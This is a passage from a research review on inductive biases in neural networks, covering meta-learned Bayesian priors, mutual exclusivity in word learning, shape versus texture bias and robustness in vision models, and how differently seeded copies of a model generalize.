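The first test of the meta-trained LSTM used 56 formal languages that meta-training had not included. It compared the network with a Bayesian learner by Yang and Piantadosi, which searches for explicit rules, and with an LSTM that started from random weights. The randomly initialized LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The meta-trained LSTM needed only slightly more examples than the Bayesian learner, and it learned each language in at most five minutes, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

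McCoy and Griffiths then trained both LSTMs on 8.6 million words parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between at each step. The meta-trained network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. The difference was consistent across 40 runs but amounted to less than half a percent, because a bias has little effect with so much training data.

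### Right forecasts for the wrong reasons

To look for larger effects, McCoy and Griffiths used the operations in their prior to make two predictions about English. The operation that repeats a piece should help the network with nested phrases, as in "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue." The operation that makes two parts of a string match should increase priming, the tendency to assign a sentence a higher probability just after a similar one. The first prediction held on most of twelve tests and the second on all four.

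They then tested these explanations by removing one operation at a time from the prior and repeating the meta-training. On formal languages, each removal hurt performance on languages that needed the missing operation, as expected. On English, removing repetition made the network worse at nested phrases on average, but unexpectedly, so did removing the matching operation. Removing the matching operation also left priming unchanged, so something else must have caused the increase in priming.

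McCoy and Griffiths conclude that their method reliably gives a network the intended bias on languages like those in meta-training, but that its effects are "less predictable" elsewhere. Although they wrote the prior themselves, they could predict only some of its effects on English.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) found that the meta-trained network has limits on the formal languages too. The original score covers only the 25 most probable strings of a language, and the comment tested much longer ones. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the original measure. It ended strings in the right place up to 38 As but stopped too early on every longer string. The Bayesian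 learner, which had found the rule, has no such limit.

About two in ten million strings in this language have more than 38 As, so testing on random samples would almost never reveal the failure. The limit was also hard to predict from the amount of training. It was 51 As after 10 training strings, 38 after 1,000 and 45 after 100,000.

The bias can also weaken as training continues. Meta-training sets only the starting weights, and nothing in the later training keeps the network near them. McCoy and Griffiths stopped after 6 passes through a set of 10 strings, or 15 passes through a set of 100. Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes and found that the network increasingly fitted its training strings at the expense of unseen ones, most clearly in languages with many different strings. A Bayesian prior, by contrast, keeps influencing the result however long the learner considers the same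 data. Predicting what a meta-trained network will do therefore also requires knowing how much further training it will get.

The network may not have acquired the preference for simple rules that the prior describes. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that meta-training on a single formal language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, if that language encouraged the network to develop a useful mechanism, such as a counter. They conclude that the networks acquire mechanisms rather than a preference for simplicity. The removal tests by McCoy and Griffiths fit both accounts, because removing an operation from the prior also removes practice with the mechanism that carries it out. But the accounts differ on how well the network would learn a simple language that needs a mechanism it has never practised.

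### Why ordinary training can reverse mutual exclusivity

Both methods try to add a bias that ordinary training does not supply. With mutual exclusivity, ordinary training can produce the opposite bias. Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, gave networks 100 words and 100 objects in one-to-one pairs and trained them on 90 of the pairs. A learner that had noticed the pattern would give all the probability for a new word to the ten unused objects, while a network with no preference would give them about 10%. None of the more than 400 configurations tested behaved like the learner that had noticed the pattern, and almost all moved towards giving the unused objects no probability.

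The reason lies in how such a network learns. It gives each object j a score, z_j, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)

The sum runs over all 100 objects. Training makes the correct object, t, more probable by reducing the loss −log p_t. The slope of this loss is p_t − 1 with respect to the correct object's score and p_j with respect to the score of any other object j. Each training step moves the scores against these slopes, so it raises the correct object's score in proportion to 1 − p_t and lowers every other object's score in proportion to that object's probability.

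Every object starts with a probability of about 0.01. If the probabilities stayed there for one pass through the 90 pairs, the score of an object with a trained name would be pushed up once by 0.99 and down 89 times by 0.01 each time, for a total of +0.10. The score of an unused object would be pushed down 90 times, for a total of −0.90. Some of the weights behind each score are the same for every word, so these pushes also affect the scores for a word the network has never seen.

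The resulting bias is strong, consistent and easy to predict from the training objective, but it is the opposite of a child's, so someone who expected the network to behave like a three-year-old would almost always be wrong.

This bias also suits the data poorly. Gandhi and Lake showed a network the images of ImageNet one after another. After about 9,000 images, it gave a total probability of less than 5% to the categories it had not yet seen, although more than 5% of images came from new categories until about 111,000 images. In a test on handwritten characters, they added a constant to the scores of all unseen categories whenever an outside signal indicated that a character was new, and the network made fewer errors on new categories. Adding the constant is a simple way to steer the network, but something else has to recognise what is new.

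MLC can train networks to give different instructions different meanings. Lake and Baroni asked 29 people to guess the outputs of seven made-up instructions without any examples, and 27 of them gave every instruction a different output. A network trained on people's answers did the same in 99% of its samples. But the test used the same kind of instructions as the training, so it does not show whether the network would assume that a new word names an unnamed object in a picture. In another of their experiments, MLC did not reproduce finer details of people's biases that it had not been trained on.

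### New words for models that see and hear

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can take a test much closer to the one for children. For *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) made computer-generated pictures of rooms with familiar toys and one strange object, then asked six models questions such as "Where is the dax?" The strange objects came from a set of 64 abstract shapes that the models were unlikely to have learned names for.

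The benchmark counts only pictures in which a model has correctly found the familiar objects. It then compares how often the model gives the new name to the new object (p_new) and to a familiar one (p_fam):

score = (p_new − p_fam) / (p_new + p_fam)

A score of 1 means that the new name always goes to the new object. The next table shows the published scores converted into the share of choices that went to the new object, leaving out cases in which a model chose nothing or part of the background.

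| Model | One familiar object | Two familiar objects |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 74% | 53% |
| F-LMM | 63% | 36% |
| LISA | 51% | 29% |
| Sa2VA | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | 44% | 16% |
| Choosing an object at random | 50% | 33% |

Thai and colleagues stress that scores fell sharply, by 0.46 on average, when they added a second familiar object. Much of that fall is expected, since the score of a model choosing at random would drop by 0.33. CogVLM was the only one of the six models whose mutual exclusivity bias persisted, with scores well above chance in both settings. F-LMM fell from above chance to about chance, and the other four fell from near chance to below it.

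The score also doesn't show that Gemini 2.0 Flash marked no object in nearly 90% of cases. Thai and colleagues suggest that its developers had trained it to avoid making things up, whereas CogVLM's training had always required it to mark an object. These explanations are plausible, but they proposed both after seeing the results. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

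Every model scored higher when the prompt listed the objects, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". This wording suggests that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, which is most of what a model would otherwise need mutual exclusivity to infer. MEBench tests which object gets a new name, while Tür and colleagues examine how far models and people extend a name they have learned.

Language models trained only on text seem to learn a different bias. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) reports that small models trained on speech to children learn to track repeated words but do not show mutual exclusivity.

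Networks that learn from speech and pictures together can acquire the bias without special training. Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025), in *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, trained networks to match spoken words with pictures of 13 kinds of familiar objects. They then played each network a new word, such as "trumpet", and had it choose between a familiar object and a new one. Networks trained on English, French or Dutch alone chose the new object 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bias therefore extended to words and objects outside the matching task. It also appeared with pictures of single objects on a white background, although the training pictures were cluttered.

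Training places each picture and spoken word at a point in a shared space, with matching pictures and words close together. Familiar kinds form tight groups spread across the space, while new words and new pictures tend to land between these groups. A new word is therefore usually closer to a new picture than to a familiar one.

The training objective probably explains why these networks differ from Gandhi and Lake's. Both kinds learn by making the right match more probable than the wrong ones. In Gandhi and Lake's networks, the unused objects were wrong answers in every training example. In the speech networks, only familiar pictures served as wrong answers, so training did not make new pictures less probable matches for new words. Someone who knew only that a network had learned to name things could not have predicted which of the two biases it would have.

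Oneată and colleagues also asked whether a second language weakens the bias, as it probably does in children. In five of six comparisons, bilingual networks chose the new object less often than networks trained on one language. The largest drop, from 67.3% to 63.5%, came when English was added to Dutch. In the sixth comparison, a network trained on French and Dutch chose the new object 69.4% of the time for French words, compared with 67.6% for a network trained on French alone.

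A forecast based on bilingual children would therefore have got the direction right in five of six cases. This is weak support for using children as a guide, because coin flips would do at least as well about 11% of the time and none of the six differences is larger than two standard errors. Oneată and colleagues also ran 18 comparisons across three sizes of network and report nine significant differences. They write that the bias was stronger in the bilingual networks in those nine cases, but this contradicts their conclusion and is probably a mistake. They speculate that a second language packs the pictures of familiar things closer together, so that the network confuses new things with familiar ones more often.

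## Whether a shape bias makes vision models more robust

The shape bias allows a larger test than mutual exclusivity, because researchers have measured both the bias and robustness in dozens of vision models. Robustness here means staying accurate on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures. If a shape bias reliably made models robust, an observer could use a model's bias to predict how well it would handle a distortion it had not been tested on, though robustness alone does not make a model predictable.

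### Scoring shape against texture

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced the standard test. It uses pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A technique called style transfer produces them by keeping the outlines of one photograph and replacing its surfaces with those of another. The shape-bias score is:

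shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Adults score about 0.96 on shape bias, four- to six-year-olds about 0.88, and most networks between 0.2 and 0.4, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

In this test, the model sorts pictures into categories it already knows, whereas the toddlers' test uses new words. A network could therefore score 0.9 without any tendency to extend a new word by shape.

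The score also ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) gives the answers behind the scores for several networks, including two versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One version learned its features from labelled photographs, and the other learned them by matching altered copies of the same photograph.

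| How AlexNet learned its features | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From labels | 17.5% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| From altered copies | 12.6% | 29.5% | 57.9% | 0.30 |

The scores are equal, but on most of the pictures the second network's answer matches neither shape nor texture. A third version, trained to judge how far a photograph had been rotated, scored 0.47. It gave only 4 percentage points more shape answers than the network trained on labels, but 17 points fewer texture answers. A higher score can therefore mean that a model has become worse at recognising texture, with little improvement at recognising shape.

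### A bias that comes from the training pictures

Geirhos and Michaelis tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect patterns in small areas of a picture and combine them step by step. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an "Indian elephant", and "cat" was not among its top three answers. They then trained the same design on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had repainted every photograph so that texture no longer indicated the category. This network classified mostly by shape and was also more robust, which Geirhos and Michaelis attributed to the shape bias.

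Hermann and colleagues traced the texture bias to the training pictures. CNNs learned shape without difficulty when the task required it. They learned to name a large letter built from small copies of another letter at least as accurately as they named the small ones. But standard training uses a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and that piece often shows an animal's fur but not its outline. When the researchers always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape-bias score rose from 0.20 to 0.28.

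Combining larger random crops, colour changes, blur, noise and longer training raised the shape bias to 0.62. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changes to the network's design had much less effect. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 0.15 and 0.37, about the same as ordinary CNNs.

Training data can therefore shift the bias, and so can the wording of the prompt in some models that combine vision and language. Hermann and colleagues also make the argument from shared biases. They warn that people who assume a vision model sees as they do may make serious mistakes in anticipating its behaviour, and call shared inductive biases an important step towards predictable models. However, their experiments measured accuracy and bias, and did not test whether people could predict what the models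 would do.

### A baby's eyesight as a training schedule

Yuan suggests that blurry vision helps babies learn the overall structure of objects. This has some support from children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of something are arranged, even after surgeons remove the cataracts. Lu and colleagues built the developmental visual diet (DVD) on a similar idea.

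They gathered decades of measurements of three abilities from birth to the age of 25: acuity (seeing fine detail), colour sensitivity and contrast sensitivity (seeing faint differences in brightness). They fitted a smooth curve to each. During training, the network's simulated age increases, and the curves determine how strongly three filters degrade its training pictures. The test pictures are always sharp.

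The acuity filter blurs the picture. The width of the blur in pixels, σ, depends on the picture's width in pixels, w, and on acuity, x:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x)

Acuity is a fraction such as 20/600, which means a person has to be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 600 feet. In a picture 100 pixels wide, σ is 4 pixels at 20/600 and 0.13 pixels at 20/20.

The colour filter mixes a grey version of the picture with the original:

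I_t = (1 − S_t) × I_grey + S_t × I_colour

Here t is the simulated age in months. Colour sensitivity, S_t, rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

The contrast filter treats the picture as a sum of waves. Broad waves carry large forms and narrow ones carry fine detail. The filter deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

T_t = P_max × β × (1 − C_t) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, and C_t is contrast sensitivity at age t, from 0 to 1. If C_t is 0 and β is 0.0001, the filter removes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. The threshold falls as C_t rises, and after λ months, dividing by t/λ makes it fall faster.

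The designer chooses three numbers. β sets how much the contrast filter removes at birth, and λ sets how quickly that effect fades. α is the number of months the network ages in each epoch, or pass through the training pictures, so a smaller α means more training on poor pictures. Training lasts 300 epochs, and the network reaches the age of 25 at the end if α = 1, or after 75 epochs if α = 4.

### What the diet did to the shape-bias score

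Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of these numbers on a small set of 280,000 photographs and found a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy. They then used three of the combinations, unchanged, on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Priority | α | β | λ | Shape bias, small set | Shape bias, ecoset |
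|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | – | – | – | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| DVD-P | accuracy | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | balance | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S | shape | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On ordinary ecoset photographs, the network with standard training was 63.0% accurate. DVD-P was slightly more accurate, at 65.0%, and DVD-B was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the standard network. DVD-S, which favors shape bias over accuracy, has a shape-bias score of 0.90, within the human range.

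The method works well for steering the score. Anyone who had seen the results on the small set could have predicted the ecoset scores to within 0.04. The diet also raised the score on ImageNet and in eight other network designs. But each score in the table comes from one network trained with one random seed, so we can't tell from the table how much the scores would vary if the same network were trained with different seeds.

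The order of the pictures mattered too. In a control experiment, Lu and colleagues applied the same filter strengths in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network that aged normally had a clearly higher shape bias than the control, on average over three seeds. Its shape bias was strong by about 20 months and then stayed fairly stable, even though normal ageing ends with clear pictures full of texture, which might have been expected to weaken the bias.

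The acuity filter mattered little, although earlier attempts to copy infant vision had concentrated on blur. The score was 0.41 with the acuity filter alone and 0.44 with acuity and colour, but 0.73 with the contrast filter alone and 0.85 with all three. Lu and colleagues explain that weak low-frequency components of an image contain little except texture, while strong ones carry the outline of the object. Each condition was run with only one seed, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is large.

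### Hidden shapes and damaged pictures

A model could learn to ignore texture in cue-conflict pictures without learning to see whole shapes. Lu and colleagues therefore tested models on IllusionBench, which has 6,874 pictures in which parts of a scene, such as a forest or a city, form the shape of something else, such as a guitar. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of pictures, DVD-P in 16.4% and DVD-S in 36.2%. GPT-4o identified it in 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%, though both are old models and had to pick from 1,000 labels.

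People find these shapes easily, but DVD-S still missed almost two-thirds of them. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures found only 14.3%, even though such networks are among the most shape-biased by the usual score. Someone who relied on that score would have greatly overestimated how well the network would do.

The diet also improved robustness. Lu and colleagues damaged pictures in 16 ways, including noise, blur, rain and heavy compression, each at five strengths. At high strengths, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on faults in image quality such as compression and pixelation. These results are averages over three seeds. In another comparison, DVD-B's accuracy fell with increasing blur about as people's does, but this result came from one network.

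DVD-B also resisted adversarial attacks, which mislead a model by making small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture. Under the attack that lowered the ordinary network's accuracy most, DVD-B was 39% accurate and the ordinary network 11%. But this attack changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Networks trained on adversarial attacks did well against similar attacks, but they were about half as accurate as DVD-B when heavy random specks were added to the pictures.

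The shape bias may not have caused these improvements. Robustness and shape bias generally rose together from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, but so did the amount of training on degraded pictures. Training on blurred pictures should help a network cope with blur whether or not it uses shape. Such training is a weaker explanation for the gains on noise, because none of the three filters adds noise. To separate the two causes, researchers need networks that acquired a shape bias in different ways.

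### Shape bias without robustness

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of experiment in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* They trained small CNNs on different versions of the same photographs from 20 ImageNet categories. Some versions were edge drawings, which contain outlines but almost no texture. Others were photographs or drawings repainted using style transfer. Almost all the networks also trained on ordinary photographs, and all were about 87% accurate on undamaged ones.

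The table shows each network's answers on 100 cue-conflict pictures, the shape-bias score calculated from those answers, and the network's average accuracy across 15 kinds of image damage.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
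| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted drawings | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

Edge drawings raised the network's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.75, but the network became slightly less robust. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between shape bias and robustness is only about 0.26.

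Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by the number of shape answers. By this measure, the network trained on edge drawings is more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs (46 answers against 34), but the usual score reverses that order. Their conclusion holds with either measure, since the correlation with robustness is about −0.14 for shape answers alone.

Training on repainted pictures did predict robustness, since all four networks trained this way were more robust than the two that were not. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that this style transfer improves robustness because it varies the training pictures, and that the shape bias is a by-product. This fits the case for varied data, and it means that a description of the training pictures would tell an observer more about a network's robustness than its shape bias would.

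The ordinary network also had useful features that it was not using. The researchers used blurred pictures to retrain only the small set of weights that rescale signals between layers, and accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43% to 77%. A designer who knows which distortion to expect can therefore adapt a network to it without first giving the network a shape bias.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) looked for a relationship between shape bias and generalization across 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s that differed only in training, because comparing different designs can produce misleading correlations. The more shape-biased networks were less accurate on ordinary test photographs, with no clear exceptions. On a set of unaltered photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, only strongly texture-biased networks improved noticeably,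 and the best of them had a shape bias of just 0.17.

On other tests, the relationship often differed between networks trained against adversarial attacks and the rest, so a forecast based on one group could easily be wrong for the other. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that neither shape bias nor the other two human–machine differences they studied can accurately predict a model's overall generalization.

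### Whether the score measures shape at all

The link between shape bias and robustness might look weak because of how shape bias is scored. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) devised a test that a model cannot pass just by ignoring texture. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one thing, such as a wolf, and can be rearranged to form another, such as an elephant. The two pictures differ only in how the pieces are arranged. A model's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would give a score of about 1%.

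Training on stylized pictures and training against adversarial attacks both raised the usual shape-bias score considerably but barely changed the configural score. This agrees with the result on IllusionBench. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) suggests that this is because style transfer produces both the stylized training pictures and the cue-conflict test, so the test resembles the training pictures.

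Across 86 models, robustness to noise had a correlation of 0.62 with the usual score and 0.81 with the configural score. For the tendency to classify by the object rather than the background, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.76. The configural score, the better measure of shape, therefore predicted both more strongly. But the models also differed in size, design and training data, any of which could raise both the configural score and robustness, so Doshi and colleagues have not shown that sensitivity to whole shapes makes a model robust.

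Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in cue-conflict pictures includes colour and pieces of outline, and that it covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage. People in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

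They also distinguish preference from reliance. Cue-conflict pictures measure preference, meaning which cue a model follows when two cues point to different answers. To measure reliance, they suppressed one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people took the same test.

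A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was reduced. It kept 83% when images were cut into a three-by-three grid and the pieces shuffled, which mainly disrupts the overall outline. On a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up small parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape. With newer training methods, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the six-by-six grid.

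The comparison is uneven. The researchers found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A model that kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing may still have been using the remaining texture. The shuffling result is stronger evidence, because shuffling left texture almost untouched, so a network that needed only texture would have lost little accuracy. ResNet-50 may therefore favor texture when it conflicts with shape and still depend on small pieces of shape. Predicting the effect of a distortion requires knowing about this dependence, which the usual score does not measure.

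### Two more ways to teach shape

Newer training methods have produced shape bias and robustness together under certain conditions. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small CNN to group photographs by the silhouette of their main object. This network was the only one in their comparison to score above 0.5 for shape bias, and it had the highest average accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures.

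Training on shape helped most at the start. After 100 epochs, this network classified 70.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 61.7% for a standard method called MoCo v2. After 400 epochs, it classified 71.8% correctly, compared with 77.0% for MoCo v2. The best result, 78.0%, came from 100 epochs of shape training followed by 300 of MoCo v2. Li and colleagues compare the benefit of starting with shape to the way attention to shape helps toddlers learn their first nouns. The results also suggest that a designer might not want a permanent shape bias, because many categories differ in ways that a silhouette does not show.

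Kihara and colleagues used event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so pick up edges better than flat surfaces. They trained a CNN on ordinary photographs while also teaching it to match the outputs of a network trained on event-camera recordings. The CNN's shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.38, still far below the human range, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%.

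The new network kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one under heavy compression, which removes fine texture but leaves the main edges. It kept less than the ordinary one under heavy pixelation, which breaks edges into steps. DVD-B did much better than its ordinary counterpart on the group of faults that includes pixelation. Both methods raise shape bias, so no one could have predicted the different results from that alone.

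Kihara and colleagues also tried a teacher that had learned from computer-made edge drawings. Its student and the student of the event-camera network both recognised sketches better than the ordinary network, by about the same amount. Under fine-grained noise, however, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points for the student of the event-camera network, 30 for the ordinary network and 36 for the student of the edge-drawing network. So even the description "it relies on edges" is too vague to predict how robust a network will be. The advantages also shrank or disappeared in some larger networks, particularly under adversarial attack.

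### Children and distorted pictures

Recent vision models are much more robust than earlier ones, mainly because they were trained on far more pictures. If people's robustness also comes from years of visual experience, young children should be much worse than adults at recognising distorted pictures. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) with children aged four and older, and found that even young children were about as robust as adults.

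Children of this age also have a strong shape bias, so the result is compatible with the idea that a shape bias makes vision robust. The result cannot confirm that idea, because the youngest group already had both traits. It also does not show that robustness needs little experience, because a child would see more than five million objects by the age of four at the rate that Cusack and colleagues estimate for babies.

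The finding sets a standard for human-like robustness. A network that resembles a four-year-old should choose shape over texture and handle distorted pictures about as well as an adult does. Most networks with a raised shape bias have met only part of that standard. DVD-B recognizes blurred pictures almost as well as people do, but this is evidence from only one network and one kind of distortion.

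### Forecasting a new distortion

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether a model's shape bias score helps predict its robustness. The researchers measured how much accuracy 43 image classifiers kept under five kinds of distortion: lower contrast, loss of fine detail, loss of broad forms, random noise and scrambling of the image's component waves. Shape bias and average robustness were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.79).

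Part of this may come from including several versions of the same design. The researchers give full figures for 20 of the models, one per design type, and the correlation among these is about 0.58. For single distortions, it ranges from about 0.44 for noise to 0.60 for loss of fine detail. ResNet-101 and FLAVA, a vision-language model, both kept about 67% of their accuracy on average, although their shape biases were 0.18 and 0.53 respectively.

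If an observer compared pairs of these 20 models and always picked the one with the higher shape bias as more robust, they would be right about 70% of the time. Giving each pick a probability of 0.7 would earn an expected Brier score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to each. Even this score is optimistic, because the 70% comes from the same models that the observer is forecasting.

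Heinert and colleagues propose a better predictor. They measure a model's accuracy on original pictures (Q_O), on pictures with smoothed surfaces that keep their shape (Q_S), and on pictures cut into irregular pieces that keep their texture (Q_T):

R = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2 × Q_O)

A model has a high R if it can use either cue alone. Across all 43 models, R had a rank correlation of 0.95 with robustness. For any two of the 20 models, predicting that the one with the higher R is more robust would be right about 92% of the time, for an expected Brier score of about 0.07.

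Models score higher on R if they use texture as well as shape, so the best forecast comes from testing a model on two distortions and assuming that it will respond similarly to others, rather than from how closely it resembles a child. This takes more work than reading off a shape-bias score, but using R doesn't require a theory of how people see.

Both measures predict how many mistakes a model will make, but not which pictures it will get wrong or what labels it will give them. Two models that each keep 67% of their accuracy may fail on different pictures. The best predictor also depends on the task. For models that label every pixel of a street scene, the rank correlation with robustness was only about 0.5 for R, compared with about 0.7 to 0.8 for a measure of shape bias built from the same altered pictures.

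## Whether training runs with the same bias generalize alike

Two models with the same score may fail on different pictures, even if they differ only in their random seed. If such models respond differently to a new input, knowing the network's design, data and intended bias isn't enough to predict how another copy will respond to it.

Disagreement between copies limits how well anyone can forecast an untested copy, however well they understand the training. Suppose a share p of copies would answer yes to some question and the rest no. Two copies picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The best forecast for an untested copy is p, which has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), half the rate of disagreement.

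### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

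The copies differed much more on HANS, the test set built to expose reliance on superficial cues such as shared words. Models trained on this task tend to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The table shows how often the copies correctly rejected the implication in several kinds of sentence pair where that assumption fails.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
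|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

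On the last kind of pair, the copies agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Anyone who knew about the shared-words shortcut could have predicted those answers. On the other three kinds, knowing about the shortcut would not have helped much in predicting what a particular copy would do.

According to McCoy and colleagues, chance decides which of many equally good solutions a copy of a model reaches. Suppose there are only two solutions, and half the copies reach each one. Two copies will then disagree, on average, on half of the inputs for which the solutions give different answers. A bias that sends 90% of copies to one solution cuts this to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A stronger bias therefore looks like a remedy, but it reduces disagreement by the same amount whichever solution it favours.

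### Equally good models that fail differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. If these models have different biases, they may behave differently on other data. They found this problem in many kinds of model.

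Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data because it makes a model's mistakes depend on the random seed. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. A misleading pattern like that should affect every copy of the model in the same way, so an observer who knew about it could predict the mistakes.

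D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each starting from different random weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, all starting from one network that had already learned from 300 million pictures. They tested all the copies on damaged pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

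| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on photographs with very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement between two copies on ordinary photographs | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement between two copies on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

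The ResNets' accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied between copies, but using one copy to predict another's labels would work for only 49% of the pictures, compared with 84% of ordinary photographs. Some of this drop occurs because hard pictures leave more room for different mistakes.

BiT's copies disagreed less, as expected if varied data makes copies generalize more alike. But they also shared their starting network, so the lower disagreement could come from more data, the shared start, or both. Copies with a shared start don't show the variation that comes from pretraining. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their copies would have differed more if BERT's pretraining had also varied, and D'Amour and colleagues found that the pretraining seed affects results on tests of this kind.

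D'Amour and colleagues also studied models designed for use with patients. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The stated confidence of two copies was about equally reliable on familiar cameras, but its reliability differed clearly on the new one. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied in how well they handled different skin types, although the evidence was weaker. A hospital that tested one copy could not assume that a retrained copy would have the same weaknesses.

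The proposed remedy is to constrain training towards "credible inductive biases", meaning biases suited to each application. An eye scanner's training, for example, could favor ignoring the make of the camera, and that bias has nothing to do with how children learn.

### A shape bias that nobody trained for

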